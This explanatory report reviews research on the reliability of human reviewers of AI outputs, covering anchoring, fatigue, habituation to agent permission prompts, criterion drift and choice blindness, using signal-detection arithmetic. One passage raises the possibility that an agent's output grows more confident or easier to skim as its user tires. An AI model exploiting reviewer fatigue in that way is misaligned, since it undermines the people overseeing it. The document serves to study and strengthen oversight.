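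If items arrive in random order, the best estimate of an item's final standing, on a scale from 0 to 1, is r_t/(t + 1), where r_t is its rank among the t items seen so far, counted from the worst. The best output of the day would get 0.5 if it came first, 0.8 if it came fourth and 0.9 if it came ninth. A reviewer who approves anything above 0.7 would reject it in the first case and approve it in the other two. This method is sensible for guessing a ranking but not for applying a fixed standard. Experienced judges should be less affected because they have a pool of earlier items in mind. The model suits vague qualities such as good style, but it fits poorly where the standard is absolute, as when a reviewer checks whether a reference is false.

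### Suggested labels

Many annotation tools show people a model's answer and ask them to confirm it, which can anchor their judgment to it. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 students sorted tweets into four categories. On 60 tweets that experts had also labelled, students who saw no suggestions were right 71% of the time, compared with 91% for those who saw suggestions from a fixed model and 83% for those whose model kept learning from their labels. Students accepted about 70% of suggestions in both rounds of the study, which Beck and colleagues interpret as a sign that they stayed critical.

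The study is a weak test of anchoring because 94–97% of the suggestions on those 60 tweets were correct. Each student saw only about two to four wrong ones, and a student who accepted every suggestion would have outscored nearly all the others. A steady acceptance rate doesn't show that students rejected the right suggestions. The medical labelling study described earlier is more informative because it counted how many wrong suggestions people accepted.

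Accepting wrong suggestions can be rational. Suppose half of outputs are defective and a tool's advice is right 90% of the time. When the tool advises approval, only 10% of the outputs are defective, so the best criterion c for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 rises from 0 to 1.10. The reviewer then approves 54% of the defective outputs that the tool recommends, compared with 16% of defective outputs without advice. This assumes that the tool and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. Anchoring is a bias when people follow a suggestion more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers can measure this by showing different people the same output with advice to approve, advice to reject or no advice.

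### Ratings of AI outputs

The closest evidence on AI outputs comes from machine translation, and it shows assimilation, where a score moves toward the one before it. Mathur and colleagues analysed scores from 0 to 100 that crowdworkers gave to translations in batches of 100. Among reliable workers, a score one standard deviation higher on one item went with a score 0.03 standard deviations higher on the next. Among workers the original project had rejected for poor work, the figure was 0.19. The effect in reliable workers fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale.

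These figures may be too low. The researchers used the workers' average score as the measure of true quality, but all the workers saw a batch in the same order, so the average includes any sequence effect they shared. Even when scores were averaged over 15 workers per translation, translations that followed a good one scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Some of that gap could be a real difference in quality because, as with output 4, nobody can separate the effect of quality from the effect of the previous item.

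Those workers gave graded scores, while the annotators who alternated gave yes-or-no labels to human-written text. None of these studies measured how one approve-or-reject verdict on an AI output influences the next, so it is unknown whether an approval makes another approval more or less likely. Annotators might alternate yes-or-no labels because a run of identical answers is easy to notice, whereas people using a sliding scale might start from their last score, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

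When a user approves an AI agent's actions one after another, some influence is also desirable, because earlier steps help show what the current one is for. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019), people rated the emotion in clips of speech, presented either in their original order or shuffled. Ratings in the original order were closer to the speakers' own ratings, although the raters agreed with each other less. Shuffling an agent's actions would likewise hide information that a reviewer needs.

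Developers who give annotators separate answers in random order could measure the effect from their existing records, if they stored the order. Records of users' approvals are much harder to interpret, because an agent that has just made one good edit is probably working on an easy task. Its next edit is then more likely to be good too, so a run of approvals may simply be correct.

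## Fatigue and long review sessions

A long run of approvals can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. People often blame this on fatigue, a word that covers three different ideas. Vigilance decrement means that people detect a smaller share of rare events the longer they keep watch. Decision fatigue means that they shift toward easy or default choices after making many demanding decisions. Habituation means that they respond less and less to something that keeps recurring, such as a permission prompt.

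| | Vigilance decrement | Decision fatigue | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What declines | detection of rare events | willingness to think a decision through | attention to one repeated prompt |
| Expected verdicts | more defects approved | more default verdicts, whether approvals or rejections | more approvals of the familiar prompt |
| What should help | rest or an interruption | rest | a prompt that looks different |

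Writers on AI agents often use "decision fatigue" and "approval fatigue" interchangeably. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who switch on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session, and relates this behaviour to both terms. Fatigue may not be the cause, since an alert user could also decide that the prompts take more time than they are worth.

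### Do people see less or report less?

In 1948, Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of vigilance. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer that moved in steps like a clock hand and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of these double steps after the first half hour, and urging them to pay extra attention didn't help.

A falling hit rate can mean that d′ has fallen, that people demand more evidence before they report anything, or both. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the long dispute over which it is. Two studies from 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found that only the criterion changed, though the hit rate in their experiment hadn't fallen. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch for brief pauses in a smoothly moving clock hand and found that d′ fell, even in a forced-choice version,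 where the criterion for reporting a target plays no part. Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a flash of light every 3.5 seconds, and again d′ stayed the same.

Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile these results in 1979. In one of his experiments, people listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. They tried to detect either a tone hidden in a burst of noise or a tone slightly louder than the usual one. In all four conditions, people reported fewer targets and made fewer false alarms as time went on, as they would if they were demanding more evidence. But their sensitivity (d′) fell only when the sounds came at the faster rate and they had to compare each one with a loudness held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 138 conditions from 42 studies, found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks.

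Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these apparent losses of sensitivity may actually be shifts of criterion. Lost sensitivity should lower hits and raise false alarms, whereas demanding more evidence should lower both. But Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that people in many vigilance tasks make almost no false alarms to begin with. The false alarm rate then can hardly fall, and the two explanations predict the same data.

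Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 3 checks 100 good outputs and some defective ones in each half of a session. In the first half, their rejection threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for good outputs, so they reject 69% of defective outputs and 0.6% of good ones. In the second half, the threshold rises to 3, and they reject 50% and 0.1%. In both halves, the most likely number of good outputs rejected is zero. The usual correction replaces each zero rate with 0.5%, so the measured d′ drops from 3.1 to 2.6 even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed.

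Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, they added words for other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets and so produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these similar words, only the criterion had changed. When they included all the other words in the calculation, d′ seemed to have fallen too.

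This is a good reason to distrust a measured loss of d′ when false alarms are very rare, but it doesn't explain every loss, because most of Mackworth and Taylor's conditions produced plenty of false alarms. In a critical 2017 reply, Fraulini and colleagues argued that Thomson's group ignored much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

Lapses of attention complicate the dispute further. Someone who looks away misses targets and raises no false alarms, which can look like a higher criterion and lower sensitivity. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal to separate these explanations, and found evidence of lower sensitivity, a higher criterion and more lapses. Other researchers applied the method to a larger data set and found that lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses are artefacts,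 but that it goes too far to rule out sensitivity loss in every situation.

A shift in criterion may reflect learning rather than tiredness. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 studies suggested that people begin by overestimating how common targets are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Low prevalence has a similar effect.

Research on vigilance applies only partly to approval signals. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when a signal stays in view, and a summary or code change normally stays on the screen until the reviewer answers. The vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time, is therefore a better model for someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past than for an annotator who judges one answer at a time. Where it applies, the decline can begin quickly. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which most pictures stay on the screen for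 0.8 seconds and participants must notice the few that stay for 1.12 seconds. The participants' detection rate drops within about three minutes.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue is a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of Israeli parole judges. The judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break than after a long series of cases. The usual interpretation is that tired judges choose the easy and safe option of leaving the prisoner in prison.

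Critics soon raised two objections, which Baer and Schnall summarize in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (2021). The cases may not have come up in random order. Approvals also took longer than rejections, and Glöckner showed in a 2016 simulation that this could exaggerate the effect. If a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last cases before it will mostly be rejections, however alert the judge is.

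Baer and Schnall looked for the same pattern in 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a bank made in one month on requests to change loan terms. For a typical request, the chance of approval was 36% before 11:00. It was about 4 percentage points lower between noon and 14:00, returned to roughly the morning level between 15:00 and 17:00, and was again almost 4 points lower after 17:00. An electronic system set the order of cases, and controlling for the time spent on each case made little difference, so the objections to the parole study apply less strongly here.

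The bank study still has weaknesses. Baer and Schnall didn't know when the officers took breaks, and they used the time of day instead of measuring fatigue. They estimated that deciding every case at the early-morning standard would have brought in $509,023 more in repayments that month. This estimate assumes that approval made repayment more likely. Borrowers whose requests were approved did repay more often, but the officers may have picked them for reasons not in the records.

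The bank's officers rejected 60% of requests, so Baer and Schnall treated rejection as the default. For a user who sees one permission prompt after another, the default is approval. Decision fatigue would therefore make the credit officers reject more requests and the user approve more. A researcher who chooses the default only after seeing the results can make almost any trend fit the theory.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem by fixing their predictions and analysis before they had access to the data. They studied 174 nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, using a data set of 231,076 calls. The nurses used a five-level scale to rate how urgently each caller needed care. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings and more often give the rating they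 usually gave for each type of complaint.

The best comparison came from the early afternoon, when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked about half an hour and taken 4. Both groups received calls from the same queue, more or less at random. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks. In all four of their main tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

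That ratio overstates the evidence because it depends on how large an effect the researchers thought possible. Their model allowed for effects on urgency with a standard deviation of 10 points, although the whole scale spans only 4. With such a wide range of possible effects, almost any small estimate counts in favour of no effect. For the overlapping shifts, the estimated effect was 0.07 points, with a standard error of 0.04. Had the model used a standard deviation of 0.2 points, this estimate would have favoured neither an effect nor its absence. The estimate is more useful than the ratio because it puts the effect between about zero and a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings. An effect as dramatic as the one reported for the judges is therefore very unlikely in this setting.

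The study also shows that time of day can be a misleading sign of fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8:00 and 19.3% at around 18:00. Andersson and colleagues think the difference is more likely due to different kinds of patients calling in the evening than to decision fatigue.

The researchers had no record of which ratings were right, so their results don't show that tired nurses were as accurate as rested ones. A tired nurse could confuse urgent and minor cases more often and still give the same average rating. The nurses also had software to guide them and took only about 21 calls in a typical shift. The study is the strongest evidence here against the idea that people generally drift toward default choices over a working day, but it is weaker evidence about someone who answers a hundred nearly identical prompts in an afternoon.

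### Permission prompts

Habituation seems most likely when prompts are repeated. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell AI agents, have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

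The most direct test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment, where it asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their response to this prompt.

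Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command. About 17% blocked it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, and session length didn't affect its performance. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it had let through.

Anthropic used these results to support making auto mode the default for many customers. The study measured how people review commands, not the quality of a training set. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less to lose than most users, but people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

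Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue that builds up during the session can't explain most of these mistakes. The testers may have had a habit of clicking "yes" from earlier work, not understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

The later decline is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have worked fastest and read least. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was random. By the fiftieth prompt, testers had also seen dozens of safe commands in a row, and could reasonably have concluded that dangerous ones were rare.

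In ordinary use, Claude Code users show a similar contrast, rejecting only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. If general tiredness were the main cause of the low rejection rate for prompts, users should also approve plans with little scrutiny, whereas habituation would mainly affect recurring prompts. But the gap could also arise because most commands are probably safe, plans may need changes more often, and some users reject a plan only to refine it.

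### What the fall from 17% to 5% could mean

To tell whether the later testers were less able to recognize danger or less willing to say no, we would need to know how many safe commands they rejected, which Anthropic doesn't report. We can use the 3% rejection rate from production as a rough estimate of F, the false rejection rate early in a session. That rate comes from different people working on their own projects, and it includes some correct rejections.

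With H at 17% and F at 3%, d′ is about 0.93. What happens to d′ later depends on what happens to F.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Later, if F stays the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Later, if testers read fewer prompts | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |
| Later, if only the criterion moves | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |

If testers kept rejecting 3% of safe commands, they had lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If that share (F) fell to 0.5%, they could tell them apart as well as before but needed more evidence before rejecting a command. The third row assumes that testers approved more prompts unread and judged the rest as before, so the shares of dangerous and safe commands they rejected (H and F) fell by the same factor.

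In all of these cases, an approval late in the session barely changes the odds that a command is safe, because testers approve 95% of dangerous commands and at least 97% of safe ones. The value of a late rejection depends on F, the share of safe commands that testers reject. If F stays at 3%, testers are only 1.7 times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a safe one. If F falls to 0.5%, they are 10 times as likely. The ratio early in the session is 5.7, so the few late rejections could be either nearly worthless or more informative than the early ones.

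Counting the safe commands that testers rejected early and late in their sessions would do much to settle the question. Each tester saw many safe commands and only one dangerous one, so the rejection rate for safe commands (F) should be easier to estimate than the rate for dangerous ones (H). A few thousand prompts would be enough to detect even a drop in F from 3% to 0.5%.

Another complication in ordinary use is that the agent's output may change as well as the user's attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. Anthropic's experiment partly avoids this problem because the researchers supplied the dangerous commands themselves.

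### Reviewers of AI-written code

People who review code from AI agents also approve a larger share of it as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over about seven months, covering 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) written by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

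Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. The typical size of the changes stayed about the same, so smaller changes don't explain the higher approval rates. Reviewers also hadn't become more lenient in general, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest decline in comments.

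But the agents may have started writing better code. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of the agents' code quality. Better code would raise approval of the agents' work without affecting approval of human work, which matches the data. It would also reduce comments, because reviewers would find fewer problems. To show habituation, researchers would need to give experienced and new reviewers the same code, including some with known faults. The change also took months, so it doesn't show that anyone became less careful within a single session.

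### How annotators decline during a session

The CIFAR-10H dataset provides direct evidence of decline within a session. It contains human labels for small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks. Each of 2,571 crowdworkers labelled 200 pictures, and the data include the viewing order. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 pictures and the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for only 18 workers, or 0.7%. If every worker had a constant accuracy of 95%, close to the actual average, chance would produce only one or two declines of this size.

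Half of these 18 workers had passed the project's attention checks, so the checks didn't reliably identify people whose work got worse. Their accuracy also declined in different ways. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then became much less accurate. Another's accuracy dropped to about 15% for a short stretch around the middle of the session and then recovered. An average over all the pictures would hide both patterns.

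These results suggest that severe decline happens but is rare when the task is short and easy. They provide little evidence about small declines, which would be hard to detect in one worker's 200 labels, or about people who spend hours checking long answers. For comparisons between pairs of AI outputs, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats distortion from changes in the annotator's state as a possibility to audit for, not an established fact.

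A decline in performance can also make reviewers too strict. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose false positive rate on mammograms was about 17% in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. In an approve-or-reject task, this would mean more mistaken rejections. But the study relies on comparing times of day, so it has the same weakness as much of the research on decision fatigue.

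When there is no answer key, researchers sometimes look for long runs of identical labels, which may mean that an annotator is no longer paying attention. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) checked for such runs in labels from three students who sorted tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, by sentiment. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, a trend that was clear for two of the three students. Agreement among the students also fell over the same period, but their speed didn't predict how much they agreed, so quick answers weren't a useful sign of carelessness.

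Longer runs of the same label can also appear when the mix of items changes. If labels come in random order, the average run length is 1/(1 − Σp²), where p is the share of each label. The final mix in this data set was about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. A batch with 5% positive, 50% negative and 45% neutral tweets would give 1.8, even if the annotator read every tweet carefully.

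The average length of a run of identical approve-or-reject verdicts depends on the approval rate. A reviewer who approves half of all outputs has an average run of 2, one who approves 80% has an average run of about 3, and one who approves 95% has an average run of about 10.5. As an AI system improves, its reviewers will produce longer runs of approvals without becoming less attentive. Long runs are evidence of inattention only when they are longer than the quality and order of the outputs would produce.

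## Shifting standards and unstable judgements

A reviewer who is well rested and ignores earlier items may still judge by a different standard in March than in January. This is criterion drift, a change over time in where a reviewer draws the line between approving and rejecting. It can look similar to random shifts in that line from one item to the next, or to a reviewer learning the task and getting better at recognizing defects.

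| | Random wobble | Criterion drift | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ over a short stretch of work | lowered | almost unaffected | rises with practice |
| Changed verdicts on repeated items | in both directions | mostly in one direction | mostly toward the right answer |

Learning is easy to mistake for drift because c depends on d′ as well as on the line. A reviewer who has only become more skilled with practice can look stricter, just as an unchanged reviewer can look more lenient when defects become subtler. *Perceptual learning of detection of textures in noise*, an experiment in which people looked for faint patterns over several days, is a useful model because it reports d′ and c separately for each day. If the good outputs stay similar, F is a better guide than c to whether the line has moved.

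### A model of a moving line

Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, treat the line as something that moves a little after every decision. Applied to a reviewer, their model gives the probability of rejecting output t as

P(reject) = σ(w·u_t + x_t).

Here σ is the logistic function, u_t is the strength of the evidence against the output, w is the weight of that evidence, and x_t is the part that moves. A higher x_t makes rejection more likely, so it corresponds to a lower line. It changes from one output to the next by the rule

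x_t = b + a·x_(t−1) + ε_t.

The term ε_t is a random step, and b helps set the average position. The value of a, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the last position carries over. If a is 0, each position is independent of the last and the line only wobbles around its average. If a is close to 1, the line can stay well above or below its average for a long time. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process.

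Vloeberghs and colleagues simulated people whose lines moved in this way and whose earlier answers had no influence on later ones. When they analysed the answers as if each person's line had stayed in place, they underestimated d′ and found a tendency to repeat the previous answer. This tendency grew as the fluctuations became stronger. Answers repeat because a reviewer whose line is lenient for a while will approve many outputs in a row.

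The false effect can be large. A reviewer might have a d′ of 2 and see equal numbers of good and defective outputs in random order. If their line has a standard deviation of 1 and successive positions have a correlation of 0.9, they will reject 59% of outputs after a rejection and 41% after an approval, even though no verdict influences another. Drift of this size could also hide much of a reviewer's real tendency to alternate.

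One way to check for drift is to test whether a verdict is associated with the next one, which can't have influenced it. Some researchers have subtracted this association from the one between a verdict and the previous verdict, to isolate the influence of earlier verdicts. But according to Vloeberghs and colleagues, this correction gives wrong results for some of the ways people adjust after a success or an error.

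They propose estimating the line's whole path instead. Because the method pools information across people, it needs far less data from each person than an earlier method, which its developers tested on 40,000 simulated trials. In a typical data set of 50 simulated people with 500 trials each, the estimated and true paths had an average correlation of 0.84, with individual correlations ranging from 0.59 to 0.96. The method also distinguished a real influence of the previous answer from fluctuations in the line.

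The tests were favourable to the model because the simulated people followed its rules. The model keeps reviewers' sensitivity fixed, but real reviewers' sensitivity may change when their line between approving and rejecting moves. The tests also gave the model the strength of the evidence on every trial. An experimenter controls that strength, but a developer who collects verdicts on open-ended answers usually can't measure it.

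When Vloeberghs and colleagues applied the model to data from 20 people, with 2,790 trials each, their estimates of the parameter a ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. At these values, a departure from a person's average standard shrinks by half within about 3 to 17 trials. The method therefore picked up short-term fluctuations. Detecting changes over months would require records from many sessions.

Some shifts in standards follow a pattern. *Decision Criterion Dynamics in Animals Performing an Auditory Detection Task* (Mill, Alves-Pinto and Sumner, 2014) describes an experiment in which five ferrets reported whether they had heard a tone in noise and got water for correct answers. They were more likely to answer "yes" after missing a tone and "no" after a false alarm. They also leaned toward "yes" during blocks of faint tones. A simple rule accounted for both patterns. The outcome of each trial shifted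 the ferret's threshold for answering "yes" away from a resting level, to which it quickly returned. Reviewers who hear about their mistakes might also shift their thresholds in response, and these shifts could look like random drift in a long record of verdicts.

### How much skill seems to disappear

A short derivation shows why a moving line lowers the measured d′. A reviewer rejects when the evidence x is above the line k, which is the same as x − k being above 0. If the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 and the line varies independently with a standard deviation of σ (here a number, not the logistic function), the difference x − k has a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). The distance between the good and defective curves hasn't changed, but the formula for d′ now measures it in larger units. So

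observed d′ = d′/√(1 + σ²).

A true d′ of 2 is measured as 1.41 when σ is 1 and as 0.89 when σ is 2. With a σ of 1, a reviewer who leans neither way rejects 76% of defective outputs instead of 84%, and 24% of good ones instead of 16%. The measured c shrinks by the same factor, so a lenient reviewer looks less lenient.

The formula assumes bell curves and a record long enough to include the line's full range of positions. Their order doesn't matter, so wobble and drift of equal size do the same overall damage. This damage can't be detected from H and F alone. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* explains that setting the standard deviation of the noise to 1 is an arbitrary convention. A steady reviewer with a d′ of 1.41 and an unsteady one with a d′ of 2 can produce the same table of hits and false rejections.

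The loss appears to be moderate in the real data set. Estimates of the variance of ε_t ranged from 0.05 to 0.35. If that variance is 0.2 and a is 0.9, x_t has a standard deviation of √(0.2/0.19), or about 1.03. The logistic function implies evidence noise with a standard deviation of about 1.81, so σ is 1.03/1.81, or about 0.57. A d′ of 2 would then appear as roughly 1.74.

Pooling the verdicts of strict and lenient reviewers also lowers the measured d′, even if no reviewer's line moves. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2. The lenient one has a c of 1 and rejects 50% of defective outputs and 2.3% of good ones. The strict one has a c of −1 and rejects 97.7% of defective outputs and 50% of good ones. If they review equal numbers of outputs, their combined H is 74% and F is 26%, for a d′ of 1.28. This is lower than the 1.41 from the formula because the formula assumes that the lines follow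 a bell curve, while these two lie at opposite extremes. A developer can get the correct value of 2 by calculating d′ for each reviewer and averaging the results.

### Standards that change during grading

People who evaluate AI outputs may change their criteria as well as their threshold for approval. Shankar and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people revise their criteria while grading a language model's outputs. They need criteria to grade the outputs, but seeing the outputs helps them work out what the criteria should be.

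In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent such judgements are. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of "rather than" in papers on language technology, without knowing which papers they came from, and marked each as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled (unreadable). Each researcher unknowingly judged 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80 items, and the other did so for 67.

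Those rates of 76% and 84% don't by themselves show that a standard moved. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a fixed standard would repeat only 73% of yes-or-no verdicts if the noise in the evidence varied independently between viewings, because borderline items can fall on either side. The direction of the changes is more informative. For the first annotator, three repeated items became annoying and four stopped being annoying, which looks like random variation. For the second, two became annoying and none stopped. Most of the other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure".

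Yet the second annotator's standard may well have shifted. This person found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The overall rise across the annotator's items could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). The hidden repeats were unlikely to reveal a shift between days because both copies of each item appeared in the same batch. Developers need to repeat items across days to detect such a shift.

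The first annotator's rate was steady at about 11.5% in both batches, but they reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and their rate in a later set was 17.9%. The study was small, and its two annotators were judging their own annoyance at a phrase, not approving or rejecting AI outputs. It still shows that an annotator's way of judging the material can change even when the overall rate is steady and a fair number of labels are repeated.

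### When a changed standard is an improvement

Suppose a reviewer checks contract summaries and approves those that read clearly. After 40 summaries, they notice that several contain deadlines that aren't in the contract, and they start rejecting summaries with this error. If the task calls for accurate summaries, the new standard is better, and the mistake was in the first 40 verdicts. The reviewer now uses evidence they had overlooked, which makes them better at telling accurate summaries from inaccurate ones (a higher d′).

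Repeated items alone can't distinguish this improvement from drift, because the reviewer's changed verdicts would all go from approve to reject, as they would for a reviewer who had merely grown impatient with long sentences. The difference is the reason for the change. A reviewer who has improved can state the new rule, and the people who set the task would want it applied to the old items too. Nobody would adopt a rule that requires better answers in the afternoon, or one that makes a summary defective because worse summaries have become rare.

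Sometimes it is unclear why an annotator's judgements shift. Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed their first batch before labelling the second, and the analysis may have changed what they noticed. In the first batch, 17% of the uses that annoyed the first annotator were in sentences with "we" as the subject, compared with 12% of the legitimate uses. In the second batch, the figures were 41% and 13%. The annotator may have discovered a real source of irritation or learned to be irritated by it. The researchers therefore recalculated their results within each batch and reported which already held in the first. They also kept some older papers in the second batch because a category's rarity can affect how readily people apply it.

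Even when a reviewer's standard clearly improves, the developer has labels made under two standards. If the contract reviewer approved 90% of summaries with invented deadlines at first and 10% later, the overall approval rate for equal numbers from each period would be 50%, which reflects neither standard. The developer can ask the reviewer to judge the early items again, or at least record which version of the rules applied to each label.

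### Does a stable judgement exist?

So far, we have assumed that a reviewer has a view of each output and judges it by a fairly steady standard. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to question whether there is always a view to record. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers to the same questions at another time. Survey researchers call an answer without an opinion behind it a non-attitude. People may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

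Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and chatbot were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

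These categories are based on the researchers' interpretation of the exchanges, and a score may also depend on what else the person had just seen. The 25 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent scores. For approval signals, the size of a change in score matters less than whether it crosses the threshold for approval. If scores above 50 count as approval, the two scores for the Kanye answer give the same verdict, while scores of 10 and 100 give opposite verdicts.

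Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

Annotators who were more consistent than the median also rated prompts as about 13 points more harmful than the rest did. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement of whether the prompt was harmful. If the same pattern holds for approval signals, unstable reviewers could make the labels more lenient as well as noisier.

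But the consistent annotators weren't necessarily right. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and people who give most prompts very high ratings have little room to differ by 15 points. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from the scale. If so, filtering for consistency would select strict people as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found no demographic, political or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well enough to screen annotators in advance.

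### Choice blindness

People can also defend a verdict they never gave, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers choose the better of two AI answers, 20 times each. In four of each worker's trials, Wu showed them the answer they had not chosen on the next page, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. In 91% of the 200 swapped trials, the workers' explanations didn't mention that anything was wrong.

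One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When later shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% figure probably overstates how many people were fooled. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and several who hadn't objected at the time described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also fitted the original choice better than the answer on the screen. Many of the choices may have been close, since participants agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time.

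The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone made a choice for the stated reason, or made it at all. It doesn't show that 91% of preferences are arbitrary, because the swap came after the participant had chosen, and an ordinary annotation platform would have stored the right label. Asking for reasons can still make reviewers more accurate, as it did with the students who judged AI suggestions. But showing a reviewer the item again without the earlier verdict is a better test of whether they would stand by that verdict than asking them to defend it.

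### Changes that many annotators share

When many reviewers' standards shift independently, the shifts tend to cancel out in the average, but shifts in the same direction don't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, could push many annotators toward the same kind of answer. Suppose that annotators give a share f of labels under strain, and that strain raises their probability of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ. The average preference for that kind of answer then rises by fδ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, it rises by 3 points, however many labels the developer collects.

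Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If annotators work in groups of n and their judgements have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent annotators is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These values are illustrative, because the correlation among annotators in this kind of work is unknown.

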